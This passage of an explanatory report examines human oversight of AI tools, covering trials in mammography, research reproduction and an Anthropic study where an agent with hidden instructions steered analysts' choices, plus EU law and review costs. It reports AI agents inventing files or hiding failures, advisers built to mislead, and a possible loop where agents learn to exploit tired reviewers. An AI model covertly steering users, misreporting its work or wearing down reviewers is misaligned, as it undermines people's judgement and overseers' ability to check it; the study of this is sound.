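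Better software probably explains some of the improvement since then. The Swedish programme also used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each image. Two radiologists could concentrate on the riskiest images, which might have helped even if they had ignored every mark the software made. The trial can't separate these effects. It shows that radiologists with AI did better than two radiologists without it, but it had no group in which the software worked alone, so it can't show whether they did better than the software would have.

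### Teams checking published research

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports a similar comparison on office work. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team up to seven hours with a published social science article, its data and its code. The teams had to reproduce selected results, find coding errors and suggest further checks.

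Some teams used no AI, and others used ChatGPT as an assistant. In the AI-led teams, ChatGPT did the work with minimal human oversight.

| Team | Reproduced the results |
|---|---|
| Human-only | 94% |
| AI-assisted | 91% |
| AI-led | 37% |

People clearly improved on ChatGPT's performance, but using it gave them no measurable advantage. Human-only teams also found significantly more major coding errors than AI-assisted teams. The assisted teams may have looked mainly where ChatGPT suggested, or spent time chatting with it that they could have spent reading code. The researchers offered every participant co-authorship regardless of performance, so some teams may not have tried as hard as they would for an employer.

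The teams used ChatGPT between February and November 2024, when its main models were GPT-4 and then GPT-4o. Those models are long out of date, and Brodeur and colleagues describe the 37 percent as a lower bound on what AI can do. The agents that Gao and Xiao tested in 2026 reproduced the original estimates in all ten management papers they tried. A repeat of the experiment with current agents would probably narrow the gap between AI-led and human-only teams, and might reverse it. The assisted teams' results are harder to predict, because a better assistant makes fewer mistakes but its users may also stop looking for the ones that remain.

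Brodeur and colleagues summarised recent research and broadly agree with the 2024 meta-analysis. They conclude that how people, AI and the two together rank depends on the task, and that the combination often does no better than AI alone.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Someone could eventually check whether a mammogram showed cancer or an article's results could be reproduced, but many professional decisions have more than one defensible answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who work with an agent still make such decisions themselves. The trial behind it, published in October, is the most direct test of that assumption so far.

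Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 practitioners of causal inference to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. Each worked with Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8. About 40 percent of the cooperative's members had joined a voluntary advisory service, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3 to 4 percent to be worth extending, but the board had not defined productivity.

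The analysts therefore had to make four decisions before giving a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese press account of the trial, gives the share of analysts who followed the agent on each decision.

| Decision | The two options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost | 92% |
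| How much each farm counts | Equally, or in proportion to production | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time, or compare levels and adjust for other differences | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Those enrolled, or the whole membership | 81% |

For each analyst and each decision, a simulated coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to bring up that option and make the best honest case for it. It was not allowed to invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

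The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have matched the coin flip about half the time. The researchers therefore used a stricter measure, the difference the agent's leaning made to the chance that an analyst chose option A:

$$P(A\mid\text{agent favours }A)-P(A\mid\text{agent favours }B)$$

This came to 72 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 83. The two figures are consistent. If the coin flip determined 72 percent of the choices, the analysts would have made the other 28 percent the same way whatever the agent favoured. Half of those, or 14 percent of all choices, would have matched the agent's leaning by chance, bringing the total that matched to 86 percent. This interpretation assumes that nobody chose an option because the agent had argued against it.

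The measure does not require a right answer, so it is useful for decisions that have none. It does not measure overreliance, because an analyst who accepted the agent's argument for yield per hectare had not accepted a wrong answer.

In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. The analyst switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6 percent when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan, then gave the plan to the agent. The agent wrote the code but argued for different choices on two decisions, and the analyst told it to use its recommendation.

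In most cases the agent did not have to change a view that an analyst had already stated. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its position first on 77 percent of decisions, and that on 39 percent the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts probably had no opinion yet when the agent gave its own.

**The final recommendation.** The agent's fifth randomly assigned leaning was for or against extending the service. When it favoured extension, 54 percent of analysts recommended extending, compared with 36 percent when it favoured discontinuing. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.069). They also tested whether the agent led analysts to make recommendations that contradicted their own estimates. That effect was 23 points, also not significant (p = 0.110).

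A trial with 50 people can easily miss effects of this size. A simple comparison would need about 120 analysts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 54 and 36 percent. There was also little left to decide by the time of the recommendation, because it depended largely on whether the estimate passed 3 to 4 percent, and each earlier choice could move the estimate by several percentage points.

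Herdagdelen and colleagues then tried to predict the recommendations from the agent's four earlier leanings alone. Among analysts who recommended either extending or discontinuing the service, the prediction was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, a manager who leaves the preparation to an agent but makes the final decision has less control over that decision than it seems.

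### The analysts' own accounts

After the task, the analysts explained each choice in writing without being able to reread their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. In their explanations, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Fifty-two percent considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

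Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, quoted by 新智元, called this classic subliminal manipulation, which seems too strong. The agent argued openly and honestly, and someone persuaded by an argument can sincerely give it as their own reason. The survey also asked why analysts had chosen an option, not where the idea came from. Some would have thought of the same arguments without help, although that is less likely where the wording was nearly identical. The agent's main omission was that it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

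The result still matters to anyone who reads the analysts' reports, because a manager who saw a sensible reason for measuring yield per hectare would assume that an expert had weighed the alternatives. The manager also could not have used the analysts' confidence to tell who had followed the agent. Analysts who followed it on all four decisions averaged 71, and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73, on a scale from 0 (a coin toss) to 100 (staking one's professional reputation).

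People also failed to recognise outside influence long before they used AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The prices influenced the agents, who had several years' experience, as much as they influenced students. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement.

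User satisfaction is no better a guide to an AI adviser's influence. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers were secretly designed to promote a worse option. They moved preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions, yet 79 to 87 percent of people called them helpful. The choices were personal rather than professional, and these advisers, unlike Anthropic's agent, were meant to mislead. But an organisation that monitors its tools through user ratings would probably miss both kinds of influence.

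### How far the result applies

Instructions to argue for one side probably made the agent push harder than it would in ordinary use, so 86 percent may overstate its usual influence. The agent still favoured certain options without such instructions, choosing the same set of five in 91 percent of runs, according to KIberblick. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that many teams using the same model could therefore reach a false consensus.

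Users can also unintentionally bias an agent. Miao and colleagues found that a short paragraph of opinion in an agent's instructions changed which results it reported. If those instructions include a director's opinion, the agent may persuade the analyst who was supposed to check it.

The trial used a single task with artificial data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject. An agricultural economist who had spent years with such cooperatives might have had firm reasons for choosing one measure of productivity. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' professional experience in analysis. IT之家 reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, but with only 50 participants, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from any of them.

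The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so the plan protects less against choosing an analysis that gives a striking result. The late registration is unlikely to explain an effect of 72 points, but it is a stronger reason for caution about the smaller effects. The study also had no human adviser for comparison. A confident colleague who spoke first and argued for one side might have had as much influence, although one colleague could not influence every team that uses the same model.

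### Errors with and without the agent

The same study suggests that keeping agents out of such work could make it slower and more prone to error. Of the 11 analysts who completed the task without the agent, 6 (55 percent) made serious errors of method or coding, compared with 3 of the 50 (6 percent) who used it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

With only 11 people, the true error rate without the agent could be anywhere from about 23 to 83 percent, though even 23 percent is well above 6 percent. A bigger problem is that 新智元 describes these 11 as having chosen to work without AI. They may have been less familiar with current tools, less careful or different in some other way that affected their work. The comparison therefore can't show how many errors the agent prevented. Measuring that would require a trial that randomly withheld the agent.

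The agent may have prevented some errors, such as code that selects the wrong farms, but its influence was greatest on choices where neither answer was wrong. A reviewer who looks only for mistakes would approve nearly all of the reports that analysts wrote with the agent, without noticing that a coin flip had determined most of the choices in them.

Turner suggests giving the agent standing instructions to point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. The researchers suggest that agents present the best case for every option or ask for the user's view first. The trial tested none of these changes. An analyst who gets two good arguments may weigh them carefully or just ask the agent which is better.

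### What a person can add

Forming a judgement before seeing the advice is often recommended and may help, but it doesn't reliably stop people from deferring to the AI. The analysts who had already stated a view still gave it up in most cases where the agent disagreed. The people in Sabour and colleagues' experiment rated their options before consulting the adviser, and bad advice still swayed them. In the Swedish trial, by contrast, the software scored the images before the radiologists read them, and the results were good. None of the three studies randomly assigned whether the person or the AI judged first, so they can't show how much the order matters. A more certain benefit of writing down a first judgement is that the organisation can later see what the tool changed.

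Where a right answer exists, the organisation can use that record to learn whether its staff's objections improve decisions. In the example of 100 old applications, the bank would find that the officer's objections to the tool's recommendations corrected 2 mistakes and left 6 uncorrected. It could then encourage the officer to object less, or only to certain kinds of recommendation. Without a right answer, the record shows only how often the tool changed someone's mind. Someone must still decide whether the choice should reflect the organisation's priorities or can safely be left to the agent.

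People are most likely to catch a tool's mistakes when they have knowledge that the tool lacks. General expertise may not be enough. Both the analysts and the agent in Anthropic's trial had statistical expertise, but the analysts had no knowledge of farming that they could use to challenge the agent's arguments. The lung radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed were better able to catch mistakes because they could check the tool's result against the scan.

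Suppose a loan officer objects to the bakery's 14 percent score because the business has thin margins or an old oven. If those facts are already in the file, the officer mainly disagrees about how much they matter, and a well-tested model will often weigh them better. The case is different if the officer knows something the model had no chance to take into account, such as that the council is about to close the street outside for a year, or that the baker has just won a contract to supply three schools. This distinction fits the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found, but none of these experiments varied what information people had that the tool lacked, so the advantage of such information remains an inference.

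People can also overestimate what they know. A loan officer may see every familiar customer as an exception to the tool's advice. The bank can check this only by recording the officer's reason for each objection and comparing it with how the loan turned out. It can make that comparison only when the officer approves a loan against the tool's advice, because a refused loan has no outcome.

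## Deciding where a human must remain

Most organisations do not have time to check every recommendation a tool makes, and the experiments with professionals suggest that many of those checks would achieve little. They therefore have to choose which decisions need a person, and give that person something specific to look for. The practitioners in the interviews mostly chose according to the stakes. Organisations can also consider the tools' three weaknesses, which indicate what a person might notice that the tool would miss.

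### Four questions to ask of each decision

| Question | If the answer is yes, a person should | What that person must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Is someone owed a reason? | Make the decision, or hear objections with the power to reopen it | Whether the stated reason affected the outcome, whether the facts behind it are right, and whether law and policy permit it |
| Does the choice depend on the effect of an action? | Decide on the policy before the tool applies it to any case | How staff chose past actions, and whether anyone has tested the action on a random sample |
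| Does it turn on an unwritten norm or an exception? | Handle exceptions | What experienced colleagues would do, and what the file leaves out |
| Would an error be costly or hard to reverse? | Approve the decision before it takes effect | Whether the facts that matter most are true |

This set of questions is a synthesis, and nobody has tested whether organisations that use it make better decisions. The first three questions come from the evidence on explanations, causes and norms. The fourth is standard advice, and the specialists in Vu and colleagues' study gave a version of it.

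Even when someone is owed a reason for a decision, software can make that decision if the rule is simple enough to print in a letter. A person is then needed only when someone objects.

Checking cases one at a time does little to answer the second question. No loan file shows how the bakery would do with a smaller loan, so an officer's approval of each reduced loan is as much a guess as the tool's recommendation. Someone has to examine the evidence before the bank adopts a policy of lending less to risky applicants, and again when conditions change.

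For norms and exceptions, the tool alone should not decide when to escalate, because a tool that lacks a norm will not detect a breach of it. The bank can set a fixed rule, such as sending every refusal of a ten-year customer to an officer, and let customers and staff ask for a person.

The answer to the fourth question mostly determines when the person acts. If each error does little harm and is easy to reverse, auditing a sample afterwards is usually enough. But small errors can add up. If an agent underpays 10,000 refunds by $3 each, customers lose $30,000, and perhaps none of them will notice.

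### A refund, a shortlist and a price

The figures in these three examples are invented.

A customer asks an online shop for $80 back because a blender failed after 35 days. The shop's written limit is 30 days, and an agent handles refunds. If the agent refuses, the shop owes the customer a reason, and the 30-day limit provides one. The shop doesn't need to know what effect the refund would have, unless it uses refunds to keep customers. But there may be an unwritten exception, because staff used to ignore the limit when a parcel had arrived late.

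The agent can therefore pay refunds that meet the rule, and a person can handle disputed refusals. That person needs to find out when the blender arrived and what colleagues did in similar cases. Reviewing a case is worth the money if

$$p\times c\times L>w$$

where p is the chance that the agent is wrong, c is the chance that the reviewer notices, L is the loss from the error and w is the cost of the review. Thirteen minutes of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour costs $6.50. If the reviewer notices 80 percent of errors and each costs $80, the review pays only when the agent has more than about a 10 percent chance of being wrong. Disputed refusals may well pass that test, while routine refunds probably will not. The shop should also audit some refusals that nobody disputed, since many customers give up without complaining.

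**A hiring shortlist.** A company receives 200 applications for a job, and a tool ranks them so that a recruiter can interview ten people. The company may owe rejected applicants a reason. It mainly wants a forecast of who would do the job well, but its records cover only people it hired. The ranking may also need to follow norms, such as a promise to consider the company's own staff first or a practice among managers of disregarding career breaks taken to care for a relative. A mistake can deprive an applicant of a job, and the company can hardly reverse it once someone else has started.

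The recruiter should therefore make the shortlist, using the ranking as one input. Approving the tool's top ten would not be enough, because any good candidates it missed are among the 190 applications the recruiter would never open. The recruiter could read 20 of those, chosen at random and mixed with some from the top ten, before seeing any ranks. If the tool had wrongly rejected five strong candidates, the sample would include at least one of them about 43 percent of the time. Over five similar vacancies, the chance of finding at least one rises to 94 percent.

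A tool recommends that a software company raise its monthly subscription from $20 to $22. Each subscriber costs $12 to serve, so the profit per subscriber would rise from $8 to $10. Eighty subscribers at the new price would bring in as much profit as 100 do now, so the increase would raise profit only if fewer than 20 percent of subscribers left because of it.

This decision depends almost entirely on the effect of raising the price. The company's records could make price rises look harmless if the company raised prices only after adding popular features, when few customers wanted to leave. A manager has to find out when and why earlier prices changed, and can then test the new price on a random sample of new customers. The manager should also ask the sales team whether anyone promised early subscribers a fixed price. The company owes customers notice of the change, though usually not a detailed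 reason. It can lower the price again, but customers who left may not come back.

A manager should make this decision. Software can then adjust promotional prices within limits the manager sets, and an audit can check the results. A person who approved every small adjustment would learn nothing about how customers respond.

### What EU law requires

EU law partly determines where a human must remain. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. The AI Act sets duties for providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them at work. Its strictest rules for business cover high-risk systems, including those for uses listed in Annex III. Annex III covers uses such as recruitment and checks on a person's creditworthiness, but not ordinary refunds or subscription prices.

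| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations may not base decisions with legal or similarly significant effects solely on automated processing, unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
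| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | The same dates as Article 14 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers must explain certain decisions to the people affected, if they ask | 2 August 2026, with a complication described below |

The dates for Articles 14 and 26 come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July and postponed duties that would have begun in August 2026. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

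Many existing tools may be exempt from these duties for longer, because the amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the rules start only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private bank that installs a scoring model in 2027 and never significantly changes its design could stay outside the rules indefinitely.

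Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, so it applies even when a person makes the final decision. The person affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page. Such an explanation is closer to a justification of the decision and an account of how the organisation used the tool than to a list of Shapley values.

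artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, which is the Act's general date of application. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply only from December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then, since it depends on that classification. The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and AlgoSoc argues that it may have limited practical effect beside the GDPR. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

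Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened the GDPR's protection. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), a German credit agency had calculated a score for a loan applicant whom the lender then refused. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender and its supplier therefore cannot easily avoid Article 22 by each claiming that the other made the decision.

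An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person merely sign off on automated decisions, according to guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018. The person must be meaningfully involved and have the authority and competence to change the decision. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, it must also let the people affected ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

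In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. It could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

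The words "actually applied" suggest that the Court would not accept a sensible reason that played no part in the score. The consultants at the German bank who blamed inflation for puzzling refusals gave explanations of this kind.

Both laws protect individuals, so the rules on credit scoring could apply to the loan if the baker trades in their own name, but generally not if the bakery is a company. The consultancy usd reports that lawmakers are still negotiating amendments to the GDPR and that agreement is expected in the first half of 2027.

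Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An organisation could appoint a trained person with full authority and still not know whether the review works.

### What review costs

Suppose a tool makes 10,000 decisions a month and 300 of them are wrong. The organisation has about 330 hours for review. It can spread those hours over every decision or use them only on 1,500 cases that some warning sign has flagged. All the figures below are assumptions.

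| | Check everything | Check flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases checked | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| Time per case | 2 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Total time | 333 hours | 325 hours |
| Errors among those cases | 300 | 210 (70%) |
| Share of those errors caught | 40% | 80% |
| Errors found | 120 | 168 |

Flagging finds 48 more errors in slightly less time, but only because the flags are good. If s is the share of all errors that fall among the flagged cases, flagging finds more when

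$$300\times s\times 0.8>300\times 0.4,\quad\text{so}\quad s>0.5$$

The flagged cases must therefore contain more than half the errors. If the organisation picked 1,500 cases at random, they would contain about 45 errors and reviewers would find 36 of them.

The table is also based on the assumption that reviewers never change a correct decision. When they check everything, they see 9,700 correct decisions. If they wrongly change 2 percent of them, they create 194 errors while fixing 120. Checking everything does more harm than good once reviewers wrongly change more than about 1.2 percent of correct decisions. With flagging, they see only 1,290 correct decisions, so the same 2 percent would create about 26 errors against 168 fixed. Counting the errors reviewers create therefore makes the advantage of flagging larger than the table shows.

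An organisation can replace these assumptions with its own measurements. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests planting known errors, called canaries, in a tool's output to estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch. If a reviewer catches 8 of 20, their true catch rate probably lies between 19 and 64 percent. This range is narrow enough to rule out 80 percent, but not to distinguish 40 from 60. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or the organisation will learn only how well people spot planted errors.

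The quality of the flags is harder to measure because it depends on errors in cases that nobody checked. In the example, 90 errors remain among the 8,500 unflagged cases, so an auditor who thoroughly examined 200 of these cases would expect to find about two. If the flags had captured only half of all errors, the auditor would expect three or four, which is too close to two to tell the difference. With 1,000 cases, the expected numbers are about 11 and 18, which would give a better but still rough indication.

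Some errors are also more serious than others. If the 90 unflagged errors include most of the wrongful refusals of long-standing customers, the bank might do better to catch those refusals, even if it finds fewer errors overall.

### Whether a tool can flag its own doubt

The easiest way to identify cases that need a human would be for the tool to report when it cannot answer. But a tool can also guess, or produce output that hides its failure. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents invented files or substituted other sources for ones they could not reach. They suggest giving an agent some tasks it cannot complete, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether it reports the problem.

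Suppose a bank escalated a case whenever an LLM declined to answer, and assume two different rates of guessing. If the LLM guessed in 60 percent of the cases it could not handle correctly, it would escalate only the other 40 percent, which is below the 50 percent that flagging needed in the example. If it guessed in 10 percent, it would escalate 90 percent. A low rate of guessing is not enough by itself, because a model that declined every case would never guess but would escalate all 10,000. The bank therefore needs to test a model on its own past cases to measure how often it escalates cases it would get wrong, and how often it escalates cases it would get right.

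An agent's doubts about facts can reveal only some of the errors that matter. The agent can be rightly certain of every figure in the bakery's file and still not know that officers phone long-standing customers. It can also calculate a default rate correctly without noticing that past officers gave smaller loans to weaker businesses. A predictive model's score does not replace an admission of doubt. A 14 percent chance of default expresses uncertainty about whether the bakery will repay, and the model may return the same figure whether its training data included thousands of similar bakeries or none.

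Organisations can add ways to flag cases for human review that do not rely on the tool's assessment of its own reliability. They can run an LLM several times and escalate cases where its recommendation changes, although the runs may share the same mistake. They can escalate cases by customer type or loan size, and whenever someone objects. A small random sample should also go to a person, because it is the only one of these methods that can reveal a kind of error nobody expected.

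### A safeguard, a false comfort or a source of error

The first reason for human review is that nobody can test everything in advance. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail. Some failures are expensive or irreversible, and checking only the final output will miss some of them. A person watching as the agent works may notice problems that no test covered.

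Critics reply that a person who could in theory notice a problem often doesn't. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask. He also argued that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed or controversial tools, by offering a safeguard that doesn't work. Rotterdam's welfare model is an example, since staff were supposed to filter its suggestions but biased selections still got through.

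Green proposes that an agency should have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all, and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. The public would then review that case before the agency could adopt the tool. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which at present can usually assume that its reviewers are effective until a scandal shows otherwise.

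Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." People who supervise an agent have to approve a stream of prompts, follow plans that change faster than anyone can read them, and stay alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong, so they start approving without paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers reward approvals when training the next version, and tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the agent will learn to produce more of them, which will make the next reviewers less careful.

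This position paper's evidence is uneven. It draws on long-established automation research, studies of people writing essays with LLMs, and programmers' accounts of supervising agents. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a risk, not something researchers have observed in a deployed product.

The paper also answers the objection that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with people's intentions. Part of its answer is that regulations and safety frameworks still require oversight, but a requirement doesn't show that oversight helps. A better reply is that users have conflicting needs, so even a very capable system will sometimes fail some of them.

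The third position is that people should sometimes be left out of a decision because they add errors. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues supports this for tasks where the tool alone does better than the person. Human review also adds errors when reviewers wrongly change more of the tool's decisions than they correct. The Swedish mammography trial supports a more moderate version, in which software let one radiologist read most of the images that two would otherwise have read. An organisation that removes its reviewers still needs auditors to notice when the tool no longer does better than people.

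These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different jobs. Green's criticism applies most strongly to people who approve every case with no more information than the tool has. The case for automation is also strongest for that job, provided that the outcome is measurable and the tool has a good record. Neither is a strong objection to a person who telephones the baker, finds out how the company set past prices or hears an appeal. A person who hears appeals may be worth having even if they correct few errors, because the people affected have a claim to be heard.

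Green's demand for evidence is reasonable for businesses too. A bank that relies on officers to catch errors should be able to state what share they catch. If it cannot, it should not cite their presence as evidence that a tool is safe. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes a choice between using only AI that has proved reliable and using less reliable AI under strict human oversight. The second option is attractive because it lets people use and develop their skills, but it depends on the kind of oversight that Green found inadequate.

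### What a reviewer needs

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which tiredness weakens), and the motivation to do the job properly.

**Expertise** has to cover both the work and the tool's typical mistakes. In workshops, Faas and colleagues gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's weaknesses, such as points it awarded unjustly, or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops examined how people experienced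 the task, so they are weak evidence of which approach catches the most errors.

An expert's judgement helps only if the relevant facts reach the expert. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes how an analyst's careful assessment can pass through an AI summary and a manager's briefing before an executive approves it. Each step may look competent even as assumptions, doubts and dissent are lost, which Hill calls "qualification attrition". The paper is theoretical and has no data on how often this happens.

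An agent might recommend closing a warehouse and note in its report that it left two months of orders out of its analysis because records were missing. If the slide for the board shows only that orders fell by 18 percent, the directors have the authority to reject the recommendation but see no reason to. Whoever prepares the slide should have to include any assumption that would reverse the recommendation if it were wrong.

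**Independent judgement** depends partly on procedure. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the tool's, and that nobody review output if they benefit from its approval. For example, a loan officer with a monthly sales target should not be the only person checking the tool's approvals. Anthropic's trial showed that recording a view first does not guarantee independent judgement.

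The organisation can also stop making it harder to disagree with the tool than to agree with it. The recruiting director in Lee and colleagues' interviews felt that decisions needed defending only when they departed from the software's recommendation. A company could require a short reason for every shortlisted candidate, whether or not the tool ranked them highly.

**Authority to refuse** requires enough time to use it. An officer who spends 13 minutes on each of 60 flagged cases a day would need 13 hours. If the bank counts cases closed per day, the officer will shorten the reviews, and the catch rate the bank planned for will no longer apply.

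Human authority also comes in degrees. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes several levels of intervention. A person can reject or modify a single output, change the data or threshold behind it for one case, experiment with such changes, or change how the system treats certain future cases. In one example, software warns a plant operator that a pump needs replacing. The operator can ignore the warning, or raise the warning threshold and check whether the system would still have caught earlier failures.

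A loan officer who can only reject individual recommendations has to keep correcting the same mistake. Herrmann argues that an organisation should reconfigure or replace a system that routinely needs human intervention. The bank can treat repeated corrections as evidence of a fault in the system. If officers overturn every refusal based on a bankruptcy that followed a flood, the bank should change the rule so that officers can spend their time on less predictable cases.

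### Loss of skill

Even a well-organised review may get worse over time. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the practice people need to take over when it fails, and leaves them the hardest cases.

Medicine provides some evidence that this happens with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4 percent of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the drop.

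Evidence about office work is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with LLMs, but a brain measurement during one task does not show that someone has lost a skill. Hill cautions that a survey linking workers' confidence in generative AI to their self-reported critical thinking does not show that AI caused a decline.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that authorising an agent's actions is harder to keep up with than evaluating search results, in reply to people who expect users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They may be right, but that doesn't mean every lost skill matters. A bank has little reason to preserve its officers' ability to calculate interest by hand, but it needs officers who can tell whether a bakery's accounts look wrong, as long as it relies on them to catch the tool's mistakes.

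Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task without AI, alternate between assisted and unassisted work, and take enforced breaks. They also suggest tracking whether reviews become shorter while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data to judge staff, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Shorter reviews can also mean that the reviewer has improved, so the organisation should compare review times with the share of planted errors caught.

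A bank could have each officer decide one application in 20 without seeing the score. This would keep the officers in practice and give the bank a current comparison of their judgement with the tool's. New officers would need more unaided cases because they have yet to develop the skill. Unaided decisions take more time and probably cause some extra mistakes, so the bank should begin with small loans and have a second officer see the score before any decision takes effect. If the officers' unaided decisions get steadily worse, the bank can no longer count on them to take over when the tool fails.
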